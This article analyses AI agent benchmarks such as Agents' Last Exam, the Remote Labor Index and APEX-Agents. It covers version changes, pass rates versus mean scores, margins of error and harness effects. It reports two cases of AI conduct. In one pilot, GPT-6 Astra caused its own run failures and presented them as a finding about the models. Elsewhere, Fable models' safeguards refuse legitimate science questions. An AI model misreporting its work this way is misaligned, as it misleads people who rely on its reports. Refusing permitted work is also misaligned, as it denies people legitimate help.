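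The most expensive combination in the launch table, Claude Code with Fable 5, cost $2,402 and had an overall mean score of 40.5%. Cursor with Composer 2.5 cost $87 and scored 38.5%. For each task passed, Fable 5 cost about $70, Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $15 and Composer cost $3.

Part of the reason is that providers charge very different prices for tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Fable 5 in Claude Code used about 920 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 in Codex used almost 1.7 billion but cost less than a quarter as much. Token count doesn't predict the score well either. In Cursor, GPT-5.5 used only about 160 million tokens and passed 20.7% of the tasks, about five tasks fewer than in Codex.

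Sun and colleagues conclude that spending more does not reliably improve results. This is true across different products, but they did not test whether the same agent would do better with a larger budget. OpenAI's experiments with GDPval suggest that it might, since GPT-5 improved when it put more effort into each task and checked its work.

These costs exclude checking the agent's work, which ALE's grader does for free. As with GDPval, a company would also have to pay a specialist to review all of the work, including the three quarters of tasks on which the agent fell short.

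## June to December 2026: a revised test, rising scores and different ways of reporting them

Codex with GPT-5.5 held the best pass rate on Agents' Last Exam (ALE) for about five weeks. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models and, according to Berkeley RDI, featured ALE as its main external benchmark. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.6% of the tasks. By the time Snorkel AI archived the version 1 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 38.2%.

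### From 24.0% to 38.2% on version 1

| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Mean score | Pass rate on Last-Exam | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (at launch) | Codex | 24.0% | – | 0.0% | $570 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 30.6% | 53.6% | 5.3% | $772 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.2% | 55.9% | 13.2% | $1,108 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 32.2% | 56.5% | 13.2% | $318 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 34.2% | 59.3% | 10.5% | $1,100 |
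| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 38.2% | 63.2% | 15.8% | $1,340 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Codex | 25.0% | 50.9% | 10.5% | $21 |

Opus 5.5's score corresponds to passing 58 of 152 tasks. It passed 36 of the 67 Near-Term tasks, 18 of the 55 Full-Spectrum tasks and 6 of the 38 Last-Exam tasks (two of the passed tasks count in two tiers). It passed about ten more tasks than GPT-5.5 at launch in the easiest tier and six more in each of the others.

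At launch, no agent had passed more than one Last-Exam task. Six passes are still few, but they show that the graders for at least six tasks can award full marks. This was uncertain while almost every agent failed. The best mean score in the tier rose from 12.8% to 33.9%, so agents also made more progress on tasks they didn't pass.

The cost of reaching a given score fell even faster. In the same harness, GPT-6 Luna passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5 had at launch, for about one twenty-seventh of the cost. Luna cost about 55 cents for each task passed, compared with $23 for Opus 5.5.

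### What changed in version 1.1

Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks. It seems to have replaced version 1 on the official leaderboard in the second half of October. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark scores, recorded a version 1 result from there on 19 October and noted a week later that the leaderboard showed version 1.1.

Snorkel AI doesn't say which tasks the team removed or repaired, or why, and the team doesn't appear to have published a changelog. Faulty graders like those in the ByteDance audit are one plausible reason for the changes. The revision kept some of the original tasks. Five of the eight sample tasks on Snorkel AI's new page, including the legal fees and the video storyboard, were also samples for version 1.

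The new set covers all 55 subdomains, but very unevenly:

| Industry group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Business and finance | 19 |
| Computing and mathematics | 19 |
| Health and medicine | 19 |
| Engineering | 16 |
| Physical sciences | 14 |
| Life sciences | 12 |
| Visual media | 11 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 3 |
| Education and information | 2 |
| Legal | 2 |
| Transport and safety | 2 |
| Other | 2 |
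| Social sciences | 1 |

An agent that passed every task in the three largest groups and failed all the others would score 46.7%, close to the current record. An agent that failed every task in the six smallest groups would lose 9.8 percentage points. The overall score therefore depends heavily on business, computing and health, and very little on law or education.

### The newest scores

In late November, Snorkel AI listed GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen 4 as the top three on version 1.1. The other rows come from a slightly older but more detailed table.

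| Model | Harness | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 58 | 47.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2‡ | – | – | 46.9% | – |
| Qwen 4† | – | 57 | 46.7% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | 56 | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Kimi Code | 53 | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 53 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 52 | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Codex | 51 | 41.8% | 69.8% |
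| Hunyuan Hy4 | Claude Code | 50 | 41.0% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ALE-Claw | 49 | 40.2% | 69.0% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Muse Code | 47 | 38.5% | 68.4% |

The numbers of tasks can be calculated from the percentages. Snorkel AI also describes the official leaderboard as based on private tasks, but its detailed table covers the public ones, and every pass rate in it corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 122.

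Snorkel AI doesn't explain the two daggers beside the late-November list. Leaderboards often use such marks for results with some qualification. Fable 5.2's score of 46.9% doesn't match a whole number of passes out of 122 tasks, since 57 passes would be 46.7% and 58 would be 47.5%. It could be 53 passes out of 113, if nine tasks produced no valid result, or an average over four or more runs.

The double dagger could also be a warning about the model itself. On the version 1 leaderboard, a note beside Claude Fable 5 says Anthropic may have served a less capable variant during the test, so the score may be too low. Anyone who quotes the two scores should mention the marks until the team explains them.

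Even the leading agents leave most tasks unfinished, though they often come close. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the credit overall by passing 56 tasks and averaging 58% on the other 66.

### How much the revision moved the scores

Seven combinations of model and harness have results on both versions, some of them at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and harness | Effort, v1 → v1.1 | Pass rate, v1 → v1.1 | Mean score, v1 → v1.1 |
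|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | Max → Max | 38.2% → 43.4% | 63.2% → 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Not listed | 34.2% → 42.6% | 59.3% → 73.1% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | Max → Max | 28.3% → 35.2% | 51.6% → 63.0% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Codex | High → Max | 27.0% → 29.5% | 52.9% → 58.9% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Claude Code | High → Max | 29.6% → 29.5% | 55.0% → 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | XHigh → Max | 30.6% → 30.3% | 53.6% → 48.4% |
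| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | Not listed → Off | 30.3% → 5.7% | 49.4% → 26.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% on version 1 and 42.6% on version 1.1. This 8.4-point gain came from the change of version and is more than twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on version 1. Someone who compared the two scores without noticing the versions would think the model had improved. The revision also moved Kimi K3 from slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol to well ahead of it.

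Astra passed 52 tasks on both versions, and Kimi K3 passed 43 on both. This is what would happen if the team had simply deleted 30 tasks that both models failed. The mean scores allow a check. If the team only deleted tasks, an agent's average score on the deleted ones would be:

(152 × mean score on version 1 − 122 × mean score on version 1.1) ÷ 30

For Astra, this is (152 × 59.3 − 122 × 73.1) ÷ 30, or about 3%. For Opus 5.5 it is 29%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol 75%. Sol is unlikely to have done that well on 30 tasks where its successor, Astra, earned almost nothing. Something else must have changed, such as the graders, the briefs or the agents' luck in a new run. Readers therefore cannot convert a version 1 score into a version 1.1 score by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

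Snorkel AI's page for version 1.1 has no results by difficulty tier either, so Opus 5.5's 15.8% on Last-Exam has no newer counterpart.

### The same agent with other settings

In the last row of the table, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate falls from 30.3% to 5.7%. This drop has little to do with the revision, because the model ran on version 1.1 with reasoning switched off.

Once a model does reason, more effort seems to matter much less. LLM Reference copied OpenAI's chart of GPT-6.1 Terra's results at five effort levels:

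| Effort | Low | Medium | High | XHigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.9% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 58.5% | 60.0% |

The scores span 4.1 points, and High scored slightly below Medium. Differences that small could be partly due to chance, given the variation Sun and colleagues found between repeated runs.

The score of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code changed much more, even though the version stayed the same. The agent passed 15.8% of the tasks in the launch table and 27.0% on the later leaderboard.

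| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Launch table | Later leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 26.9% | 43.3% |
| Full-Spectrum | 10.9% | 23.6% |
| Last-Exam | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Overall pass rate | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Cost | $1,894 | $3,985 |

This difference of 17 tasks probably comes from a new run with different settings. The cost doubled, which suggests that the agent worked longer or with more effort, but the leaderboard doesn't list the effort level for this row. Easier graders can't be the main reason, because several other results stayed exactly the same, including 20.5% for GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw and 12.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

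Fable 5's score also rose, from 22.0% to 25.7%, and its cost from $2,402 to $4,340. The later leaderboard does not include GPT-5.4's oddly low launch score in Codex, which supports the suspicion that the run had a technical fault.

These changes weaken some of the conclusions from the launch. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code originally scored lower than the older Opus 4.7 in Cursor, but in the newer run it is about six points ahead. A comparison of harnesses depends on the settings used in each, and a single poor run can make a product look much worse than it is.

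### Two measures under one name

OpenAI's release for GPT-5.6 gives two scores for Sol, as GMagazine noticed. The text gives a new high of 53.6, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5, while the table lists 52.7% for Sol and 40.5% for Fable 5.

All three figures are evidently mean scores. Berkeley RDI gives Sol an average score of 53.6 out of 100 and a pass rate of 30.6%. The small difference between that average and 52.7 could come from a repeated run or another effort level. The 40.5% equals Fable 5's mean score in the launch results, when its pass rate was 22.0%. A reader who took 52.7% for the share of tasks completed would think Sol had completed more than half of them, but it fully completed fewer than a third.

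The 13.1-point lead is also out of date. With Fable 5's later results, Sol leads by 4.9 points on either measure.

OpenAI's 60.0% for GPT-6.1 Terra must also be a mean score, because the best pass rate on the version 1 leaderboard was 38.2%. LLM Reference notes that OpenAI labelled the chart version 1 when the official leaderboard already showed version 1.1.

Google DeepMind has reported both measures. According to LLM Reference, Google DeepMind's 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October was a pass rate, measured with the ALE-Claw harness. The 75.8% in a Google DeepMind model card in November was an average of partial grades, measured with the company's own Antigravity harness. That figure is probably for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a mean score of 77.4% on the official leaderboard. Carbon leads Argon there by 5.7 points in pass rate and 8.4 in mean score, much less than the 36-point difference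 between the two reported figures.

Argon's score of 39.5% also appears to come from version 1, because it matches 60 of 152 tasks but no whole number of tasks out of 122. If so, Argon scored higher than Opus 5.5, which got 38.2%. However, Google DeepMind ran the test itself, and the archived leaderboard doesn't include the result.

Among other developers, Moonshot announced a pass rate of 43.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, almost the same as the leaderboard's 43.4%, and MiniMax announced 29.6% for M3.1 Flash. At least two further results in LLM Reference's list are for the command-line subset, which has only 105 tasks in version 1.

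LLM Reference warns readers to preserve the labels for harness and mode, but it ranks all these figures in one column. It also calculates a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November. That number is the difference between Moonshot's pass rate for Kimi and Google DeepMind's mean score for Gemini, so it does not measure progress.

Both measures are legitimate. Berkeley RDI's July newsletter gave both for Sol, which takes one extra number and prevents the confusion. (The same newsletter also gives 25.2% as the best agent's pass rate, a figure left over from before Sol.)

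### One task is 0.8 points

The formula for the margin of error on the Remote Labor Index works for ALE too. For a pass rate of 45% on 122 tasks, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 122) = 0.088

That is about 9 percentage points either way, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 47.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 56% on similar tasks. The model passed one more task than Qwen 4 and two more than Gemini 4 Carbon, too small a difference to tell which of the three is best.

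Comparing two agents is somewhat easier than these margins suggest, because both attempt the same tasks. A set that happens to be hard lowers both scores. What matters is the number of tasks that only one of the two agents passed:

Margin for the difference ≈ 1.96 × √(tasks that only one agent passed) ÷ 122

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 11 more tasks than Muse Wonder, a lead of 9.0 points. If Astra passed 18 tasks that Muse Wonder failed, and Muse Wonder passed 7 that Astra failed, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √25 ÷ 122, or 8.0 points, and the lead would be just large enough to be convincing. If the numbers were 23 and 12, the lead would be the same but the margin of error would be 9.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Snorkel AI's table doesn't show which tasks each agent passed, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

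The revision cut the set from 152 tasks to 122, which widens every margin of error by about 12%. On the 1,017 finished tasks in the private pool, the margin for a score of 45% would be only about 3 points, or somewhat more because many of those tasks share a workflow. None of these margins includes variation between runs or errors by the graders.

### Before quoting an ALE score

- **Version:** Scores on the 152 tasks of version 1, the 122 of version 1.1 and the command-line subset are not interchangeable.
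- **Measure:** As of early December 2026, a figure above 50% for the whole public set is almost certainly a mean score.
- **Harness and effort:** Opus 4.8 gained 11 points between two runs in the same harness, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.7% with reasoning off.
- **Who ran the test:** A developer may use its own harness and settings, as Google DeepMind did in November.
- **Date:** Old figures stay online. Snorkel AI's page for version 1.1 still has a chart with 15.8% as the best result in Claude Code, although the table above it has 43.4%.
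- **Size of the lead:** On version 1.1, multiply the gap in pass rate by 1.22 to get the number of tasks. A lead of two or three tasks doesn't establish which agent is better.

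## Why the same agents score so differently

In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.5% of the tasks on one benchmark of professional work, 43.4% on another, 21.3% on a third and fewer than 8% on a fourth. These benchmarks differ in what counts as success, the kind and length of the work, how their makers chose the tasks, and the tools and money that agents get. Hardly anyone has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, and much of the evidence about why the scores differ is therefore indirect.

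The 73.5% comes from APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists current scores on APEX-Agents and on a newer test for accountants.

### Three models compared

| Benchmark | Unit | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Harness | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Pass rate | – | – | – | – | – |
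| GDPval | Win-or-tie rate | – | – | – | – | – |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Elo rating | 1866 | Not in the top 15 | 1830 | Stirrup | Late November |
| Remote Labor Index | Automation rate | 21.3% | 20.8% | 41.3% | Not stated | November |
| ALE v1.1 | Pass rate | 43.4% | 42.6% | 46.9%‡ | Claude Code (Opus), Codex (Astra), not stated (Fable) | October–November |
| ALE v1.1 | Mean score | 71.6% | 73.1% | – | Claude Code (Opus), Codex (Astra) | October–November |
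| APEX-Agents v1.1 | Pass rate | 73.5% | Not in the top 5 | Not in the top 5 | Mercor's own | Autumn |
| APEX-Accounting | Score | 61.8% | 57.9% | Not in the top 5 | Not stated | Autumn |
| SWE-CoWork | Assignments completed | Under 8% | Under 8% | – | Not stated | November |

Dashes mark missing scores, and the leaderboard does not explain its double dagger. A model outside the top five may not have been tested.

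Scores vary much more between benchmarks than between models. Opus 5.5 and Astra score within four points of each other wherever both have an exact percentage, but each model's scores range from under 8% to over 70% across the benchmarks. The only large gap between models is Fable 5.2's lead on the Remote Labor Index.

The dates of the scores matter as much as their units, because comparing a 2024 score from one benchmark with a 2026 score from another doesn't measure progress. The best pass rate was 24.0% on TheAgentCompany in December 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), on APEX-Agents in January 2026 (Gemini 3 Flash) and on ALE in June 2026 (GPT-5.5). Agents have improved even though these three scores are the same. The best score on TheAgentCompany has since risen to 50.6%, and the best on APEX-Agents to 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5).

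Even scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare over time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4% on the first version of APEX-Agents, and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on the current one. Mercor revised the tasks in between and now links to different agent code, so better models may not account for all of the 55-point rise.

### What counts as success

The two rows for ALE describe the same deliverables from the same runs and differ only in the measure. The mean scores are about 30 points higher than the pass rates.

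The same work can also pass automated tests and fail human review. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but reviewers found none of the code they examined ready to merge. The code often worked, but had problems such as missing tests, thin documentation and untidy formatting.

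The Center for AI Safety's AI judge likewise accepted two to three times as many of the newer agents' deliverables as people did. LLM judges can be accurate when the questions are narrower. In *APEX-Agents*, experts and a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash each marked 747 statements about agents' answers as true or false, and they agreed on 98.5% of them.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work show that agents can earn substantial partial credit without producing work that is acceptable as submitted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the institute gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to employees. According to Hong and colleagues, the work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

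In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other criteria the report met. Hong's November test, which included GPT-6.2 Astra as well as Fable 5.2, had the same outcome.

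An agent with a modest success rate could still produce no acceptable work on 11 tasks, though. Fable 5.1's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 17.9%. An agent with that chance of success on each of Epoch AI's tasks would fail all 11 about 11% of the time.

Differences in the standard explain little of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2025. GPT-5 had a score of 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, and both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index also requires two of its three evaluators to agree. If each of three graders independently had a 39% chance of rating GPT-5's work as good as the human's, at least two would do so on

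3 × 0.39² × 0.61 + 0.39³ = 0.34

or 34% of tasks. The requirement that a client would accept the work doesn't bring this anywhere near 1.7% either, since only about 18% of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables were unfit for use. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the human's, and nobody has measured how much stricter this makes them. But it would have to make them extraordinarily strict to account for the rest. Most of the gap probably comes from the projects and the tools.

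### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing grading

Suppose a task has n checks, and the agent passes each with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

Mean score = p

Pass rate = pⁿ

An agent that passes each check 95% of the time has a mean score of 95%, but it passes every check on 60% of tasks with 10 checks and 36% of tasks with 20.

| Chance of passing each check (mean score) | Pass rate, 4 checks | Pass rate, 10 checks | Pass rate, 20 checks |
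|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

Near the top of the scale, small gains in reliability greatly raise the pass rate on tasks with many checks. An agent that goes from passing 95% of checks to passing 99% gains four points in mean score, but its pass rate on tasks with 20 checks rises from 36% to 82%.

The Remote Labor Index has no list of checks, but a client's decision works similarly. In the apartment project, one wrong wall may lead the client to refuse all the drawings. A single mistake matters less in GDPval, because a deliverable that contains one can still beat a human version with a worse mistake.

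### Where independence fails

The criteria an agent fails tend to cluster in the same tasks. Tasks in *APEX-Agents* have 4.06 criteria on average, and Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5%. If meeting one criterion were independent of meeting the others, it would meet all of them on about 0.395^4.06, or 2%, of tasks, but its pass rate was 24.0%. Some tasks have only one criterion, which raises the expected rate, but probably not by that much. More likely, the agent understood some tasks and got everything right, while on others an early mistake made the later work wrong.

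Gates have the same effect by design, because a file that does not open fails every check at once. The formula also works backwards, to find how many independent checks would produce the scores that an agent actually gets. For Opus 5.5 on ALE v1.1, this is

n = log 0.434 ÷ log 0.716 = 2.5

ALE's tasks therefore behave as if they had two or three independent checks, although many have more. This estimate is rough because some of ALE's partial grades are measurements rather than yes-or-no answers, but it shows that the simple formula would greatly overstate the penalty for a task with 20 checks.

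Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent either. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks on an average attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have passed 88% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. It passed only 40.0% at least once, and 11.0% all eight times. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why it failed all eight attempts on 60% of the tasks.

### The kind of work and the software

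Snorkel AI publishes several benchmarks of its own for different kinds of work, all of which count the tasks that an agent completes at the first attempt. Two models appear near the top of four of them:

| Kind of work | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work | 46.0% | 38.3% |
| Manufacturing decisions | 19.5% | 27.8% |
| General professional work | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Revenue operations (running a company's sales systems) | 18.4% | 18.0% |

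Each model is better suited to some kinds of work than to others. Gemini's score on legal work is more than twice its score on manufacturing, although Snorkel AI made both sets of tasks and the measure is the same. The manufacturing tasks may be harder, but difficulty alone can't explain why Gemini leads by eight points in law and trails by eight in manufacturing.

The form of the deliverable also affects scores. In the first version of APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks required only a written reply, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio. The three best agents scored 5 to 7 points lower on the tasks that required a spreadsheet, document or presentation. The Remote Labor Index requires deliverables much less like a written reply, including videos and 3D models that agents have to make in software they use badly.

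This is probably the main reason that agents score higher on office benchmarks than on the Remote Labor Index, but the evidence is indirect. No one has published a test in which the same agents do office work and multimedia work of equal length, judged by the same standard.

### Length and missing context

At first sight, longer work seems to lead to lower scores. Experts who had not written the APEX-Agents tasks took an average of 1.37 hours per task on a sample of 96. The median is 5 hours for GDPval's tasks and 11.5 hours for the Remote Labor Index's projects, and the scores fall in that order.

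In the Remote Labor Index, however, agents do no worse on longer projects, whereas in GDPval they did worse on longer tasks. Both findings can hold if length predicts difficulty among similar tasks, such as office documents, but not across different kinds of work, such as music, animation and architecture. Length is therefore a doubtful explanation for the gap between the benchmarks, because those with longer tasks also contain different kinds of work.

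Missing context is a better-supported explanation, though the evidence comes mainly from an older model, GPT-5, which did worse when OpenAI shortened GDPval's briefs. The newest agents can succeed even when they have to search for information. In APEX-Agents, they work in simulated projects with an average of 166 files, plus mail, chat and a calendar, and the best agents now pass about three quarters of the tasks.

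Information held by colleagues may be harder to get, but the results are mixed. Opus 5.5 and Astra did very badly on SWE-CoWork, which scatters the requirements among simulated colleagues. Fable 5.2, however, solved most of the working days in ORGWorld, which also depends on colleagues. Conflicting requirements and all-or-nothing grading may explain SWE-CoWork's low scores as much as the need to ask colleagues does.

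### Tasks that earlier agents failed

Benchmark makers often look for tasks that current agents can't do. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could test them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to be harder. ALE's public set deliberately includes its hardest tasks, and the Remote Labor Index left out writing because AI could already do much of it.

The first APEX-Agents results may show this. All three models that the experts used for trials scored about 18%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which they didn't use, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. The tasks may have been especially hard for the three models whose failures helped shape them. But this explanation is a conjecture, because GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Grok 4, which the experts didn't use either, scored only 15.2%.

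Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI dropped a basic chart from their test for the opposite reason: Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is reasonable if the aim is to see what AI still can't do, but it means that a score of zero acceptable tasks leaves out the part of the job that AI already does.

New tasks can lower scores even when the type of work stays the same. Mercor extended BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, with tasks by its own experts:

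| Model | Original BrowseComp | Extended version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | 26.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | 28.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | 37.6 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | 36.1 points |

Training on the public questions could explain such drops, and so could harder new questions. Harder questions would lower every model's score, but some models lost almost three times as many points as others, which suggests that something else may be involved. Developers can train on GDPval's public tasks but not on most of the Remote Labor Index, which may be part of why agents score lower on the index.

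### Harness, time, money and refusals

A change of harness can double a score. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Astra passed 16 of the 101 tasks (15.8%) in Codex and 8 (7.9%) in ChatGPT, according to Snorkel AI. With so few passes, chance may explain part of the gap. The choice of tools made a similar difference to Opus 4.8's score on TheAgentCompany.

But resources can't explain why Opus 5.5 scores lower on the Remote Labor Index than on ALE if Anthropic's November runs of the Remote Labor Index used a set-up like the one from July. In the July runs, agents had almost five times as long as ALE allows, a budget of at least $50 per project and the help of a critic. Opus 5.5 spent an average of 87 minutes per task on v1.1, and about $9 per task on version 1.

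Extra effort doesn't reliably help on Agents' Last Exam. Opus 5.5 wrote four times as much text as Astra on v1.1 but got almost the same results.

Scores for Claude Fable models can also depend on how evaluators treat refusals, because Anthropic's safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity can block legitimate tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures.

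Refusals had a much smaller effect on ALE. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, compared with 22.0% in the launch table. Refusals are even less likely to affect the Remote Labor Index, since few animation or architecture projects involve biology or computer security.

### Do the benchmarks rank models alike?

Newer generations of models score higher on most benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on both the Remote Labor Index and the first version of ALE, and the current leaders on APEX-Agents score far higher than January's leaders did. GDPval-AA is a partial exception, because Astra scored lower on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

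Agents can keep almost the same ranking when grading becomes more or less strict. The Center for AI Safety's judge graded too generously, but its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. The center considers such a judge useful for tracking relative progress, though not for measuring how much work AI can do.

The ranking is much less stable among models of the same generation. In mid-2026, Fable 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 on both GDPval-AA and the Remote Labor Index, and Opus 4.8 was ahead of GPT-5.5. When ALE launched, GPT-5.5 ranked first on it and Opus 4.8 last. After a new run, Opus 4.8 scored higher on ALE than Fable 5. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from settings rather than from what the benchmarks measure.

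Real differences between models also affect scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits Epoch AI's combined index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues found a similar weakness in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on their benchmark, GDPx, but did badly at software engineering. A benchmark with more programming tasks would rank these models differently from one with more mathematics, even if both were graded perfectly.

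The overall rank on any of these tests is therefore weak guidance for a company choosing between two leading models. Results on tasks like the company's own would be more useful.

### Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5

Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects in the Remote Labor Index as Opus 5.5, but its pass rate on ALE v1.1 was only slightly higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers the Remote Labor Index result proof that Fable 5.2 can do work that was previously impossible for AI. He also notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA and on AA-Briefcase, a test of longer business projects, and links this to the fact that both benchmarks rely on a judge instead of fully objective grading. But people also judge the deliverables in the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 did much better, so reliance on judgment can't be the whole explanation.

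The mix of work is a better candidate. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of video, 3D models and design, and Anthropic lists vision among the areas where Fable 5.2 improved. Only 27 of ALE's 122 tasks are in engineering or visual media. If Fable 5.2 had gained 20 points on those tasks and none elsewhere, its overall lead would be:

20 × 27 ÷ 122 = 4.4 points

The actual lead is 3.5 points. The close match does not prove the explanation, since Fable 5.2's ALE results by field aren't public.

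A second possibility is that Fable 5.2 makes slightly fewer mistakes in everything. If a project had 20 independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 92.6% to 95.7% would nearly double the automation rate, from Opus 5.5's score to Fable 5.2's.

But a general improvement of this kind should also appear on ALE. Under the independence formula, the same proportional change in reliability can be carried over to another test, whatever the number of checks:

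log 0.413 ÷ log 0.213 = 0.57

0.434^0.57 = 0.62

Fable 5.2 would then pass about 62% of ALE's tasks, 15 percentage points more than it actually did. Either its gains are concentrated in certain kinds of work, or it fails many of the remaining tasks for reasons that more care can't fix, such as missing specialist knowledge or a faulty grader. The prediction would also be less reliable if failures cluster.

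Refusals could hide part of Fable 5.2's ability on ALE, where 31 of the 122 tasks are in health or life sciences. Its odd percentage may mean that the score leaves out nine tasks. If all nine were refusals, counting them as failures would lower the score to 43.4%, the same as Opus 5.5's, and counting them as passes would raise it to 50.8%, still far from double Opus 5.5's score.

Chance might explain some of the contrast. The margin of error for the 20-point lead on the Remote Labor Index is about 8 points, and the margin for the 3.5-point lead on ALE is likely to be about as large. The true leads could be closer together, perhaps both near 12 points, but that would require chance to have widened the first lead and narrowed the second. The most plausible explanation seems to be the mix of work, combined with some chance.

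### Experiments that would separate the causes

| Cause | Strength of the evidence | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | Shown for identical deliverables | Have people judge, as clients would, the ALE deliverables that scripts have already graded |
| Kind of work and software | Probable | Give the same agents office and multimedia projects of equal length, with one harness and one standard |
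| Length | Doubtful across different kinds of work | Divide long projects into parts and compare results on the parts with results on the whole |
| Missing context | Shown for GPT-5 | Give current agents full briefs, short briefs, and short briefs with a client who answers questions |
| Choice of hard tasks | Shown in the designs, but the size is unknown | Draw finished jobs at random, without trying them on agents first |
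| Harness, time and money | Shown on TheAgentCompany | Run one model on the same projects with and without the critic, and with several budgets |
| Model generation | Direction shown, but the size is unknown | Run a 2024 model and a 2026 model on the same tasks in the same harness |

The first experiment looks cheap to run. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes per deliverable in the first round. At that rate, three evaluators could judge one agent's work on ALE's 122 tasks in about 70 hours of labour in total. This estimate leaves out the added cost of the training and software needed to judge work such as a mould simulation or a brain scan. The results would show how many partial-credit deliverables a client could use and how many full-credit ones they would send back.

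Testing the critic, the second agent that checks the work, would cost more. At $50 per project, running Opus 5.5 twice on all 240 projects would cost at most $24,000 and take about 270 hours of grading. That is little compared with what companies might spend based on these scores, and the test would show how much of the recent rise in the Remote Labor Index depends on the critic.
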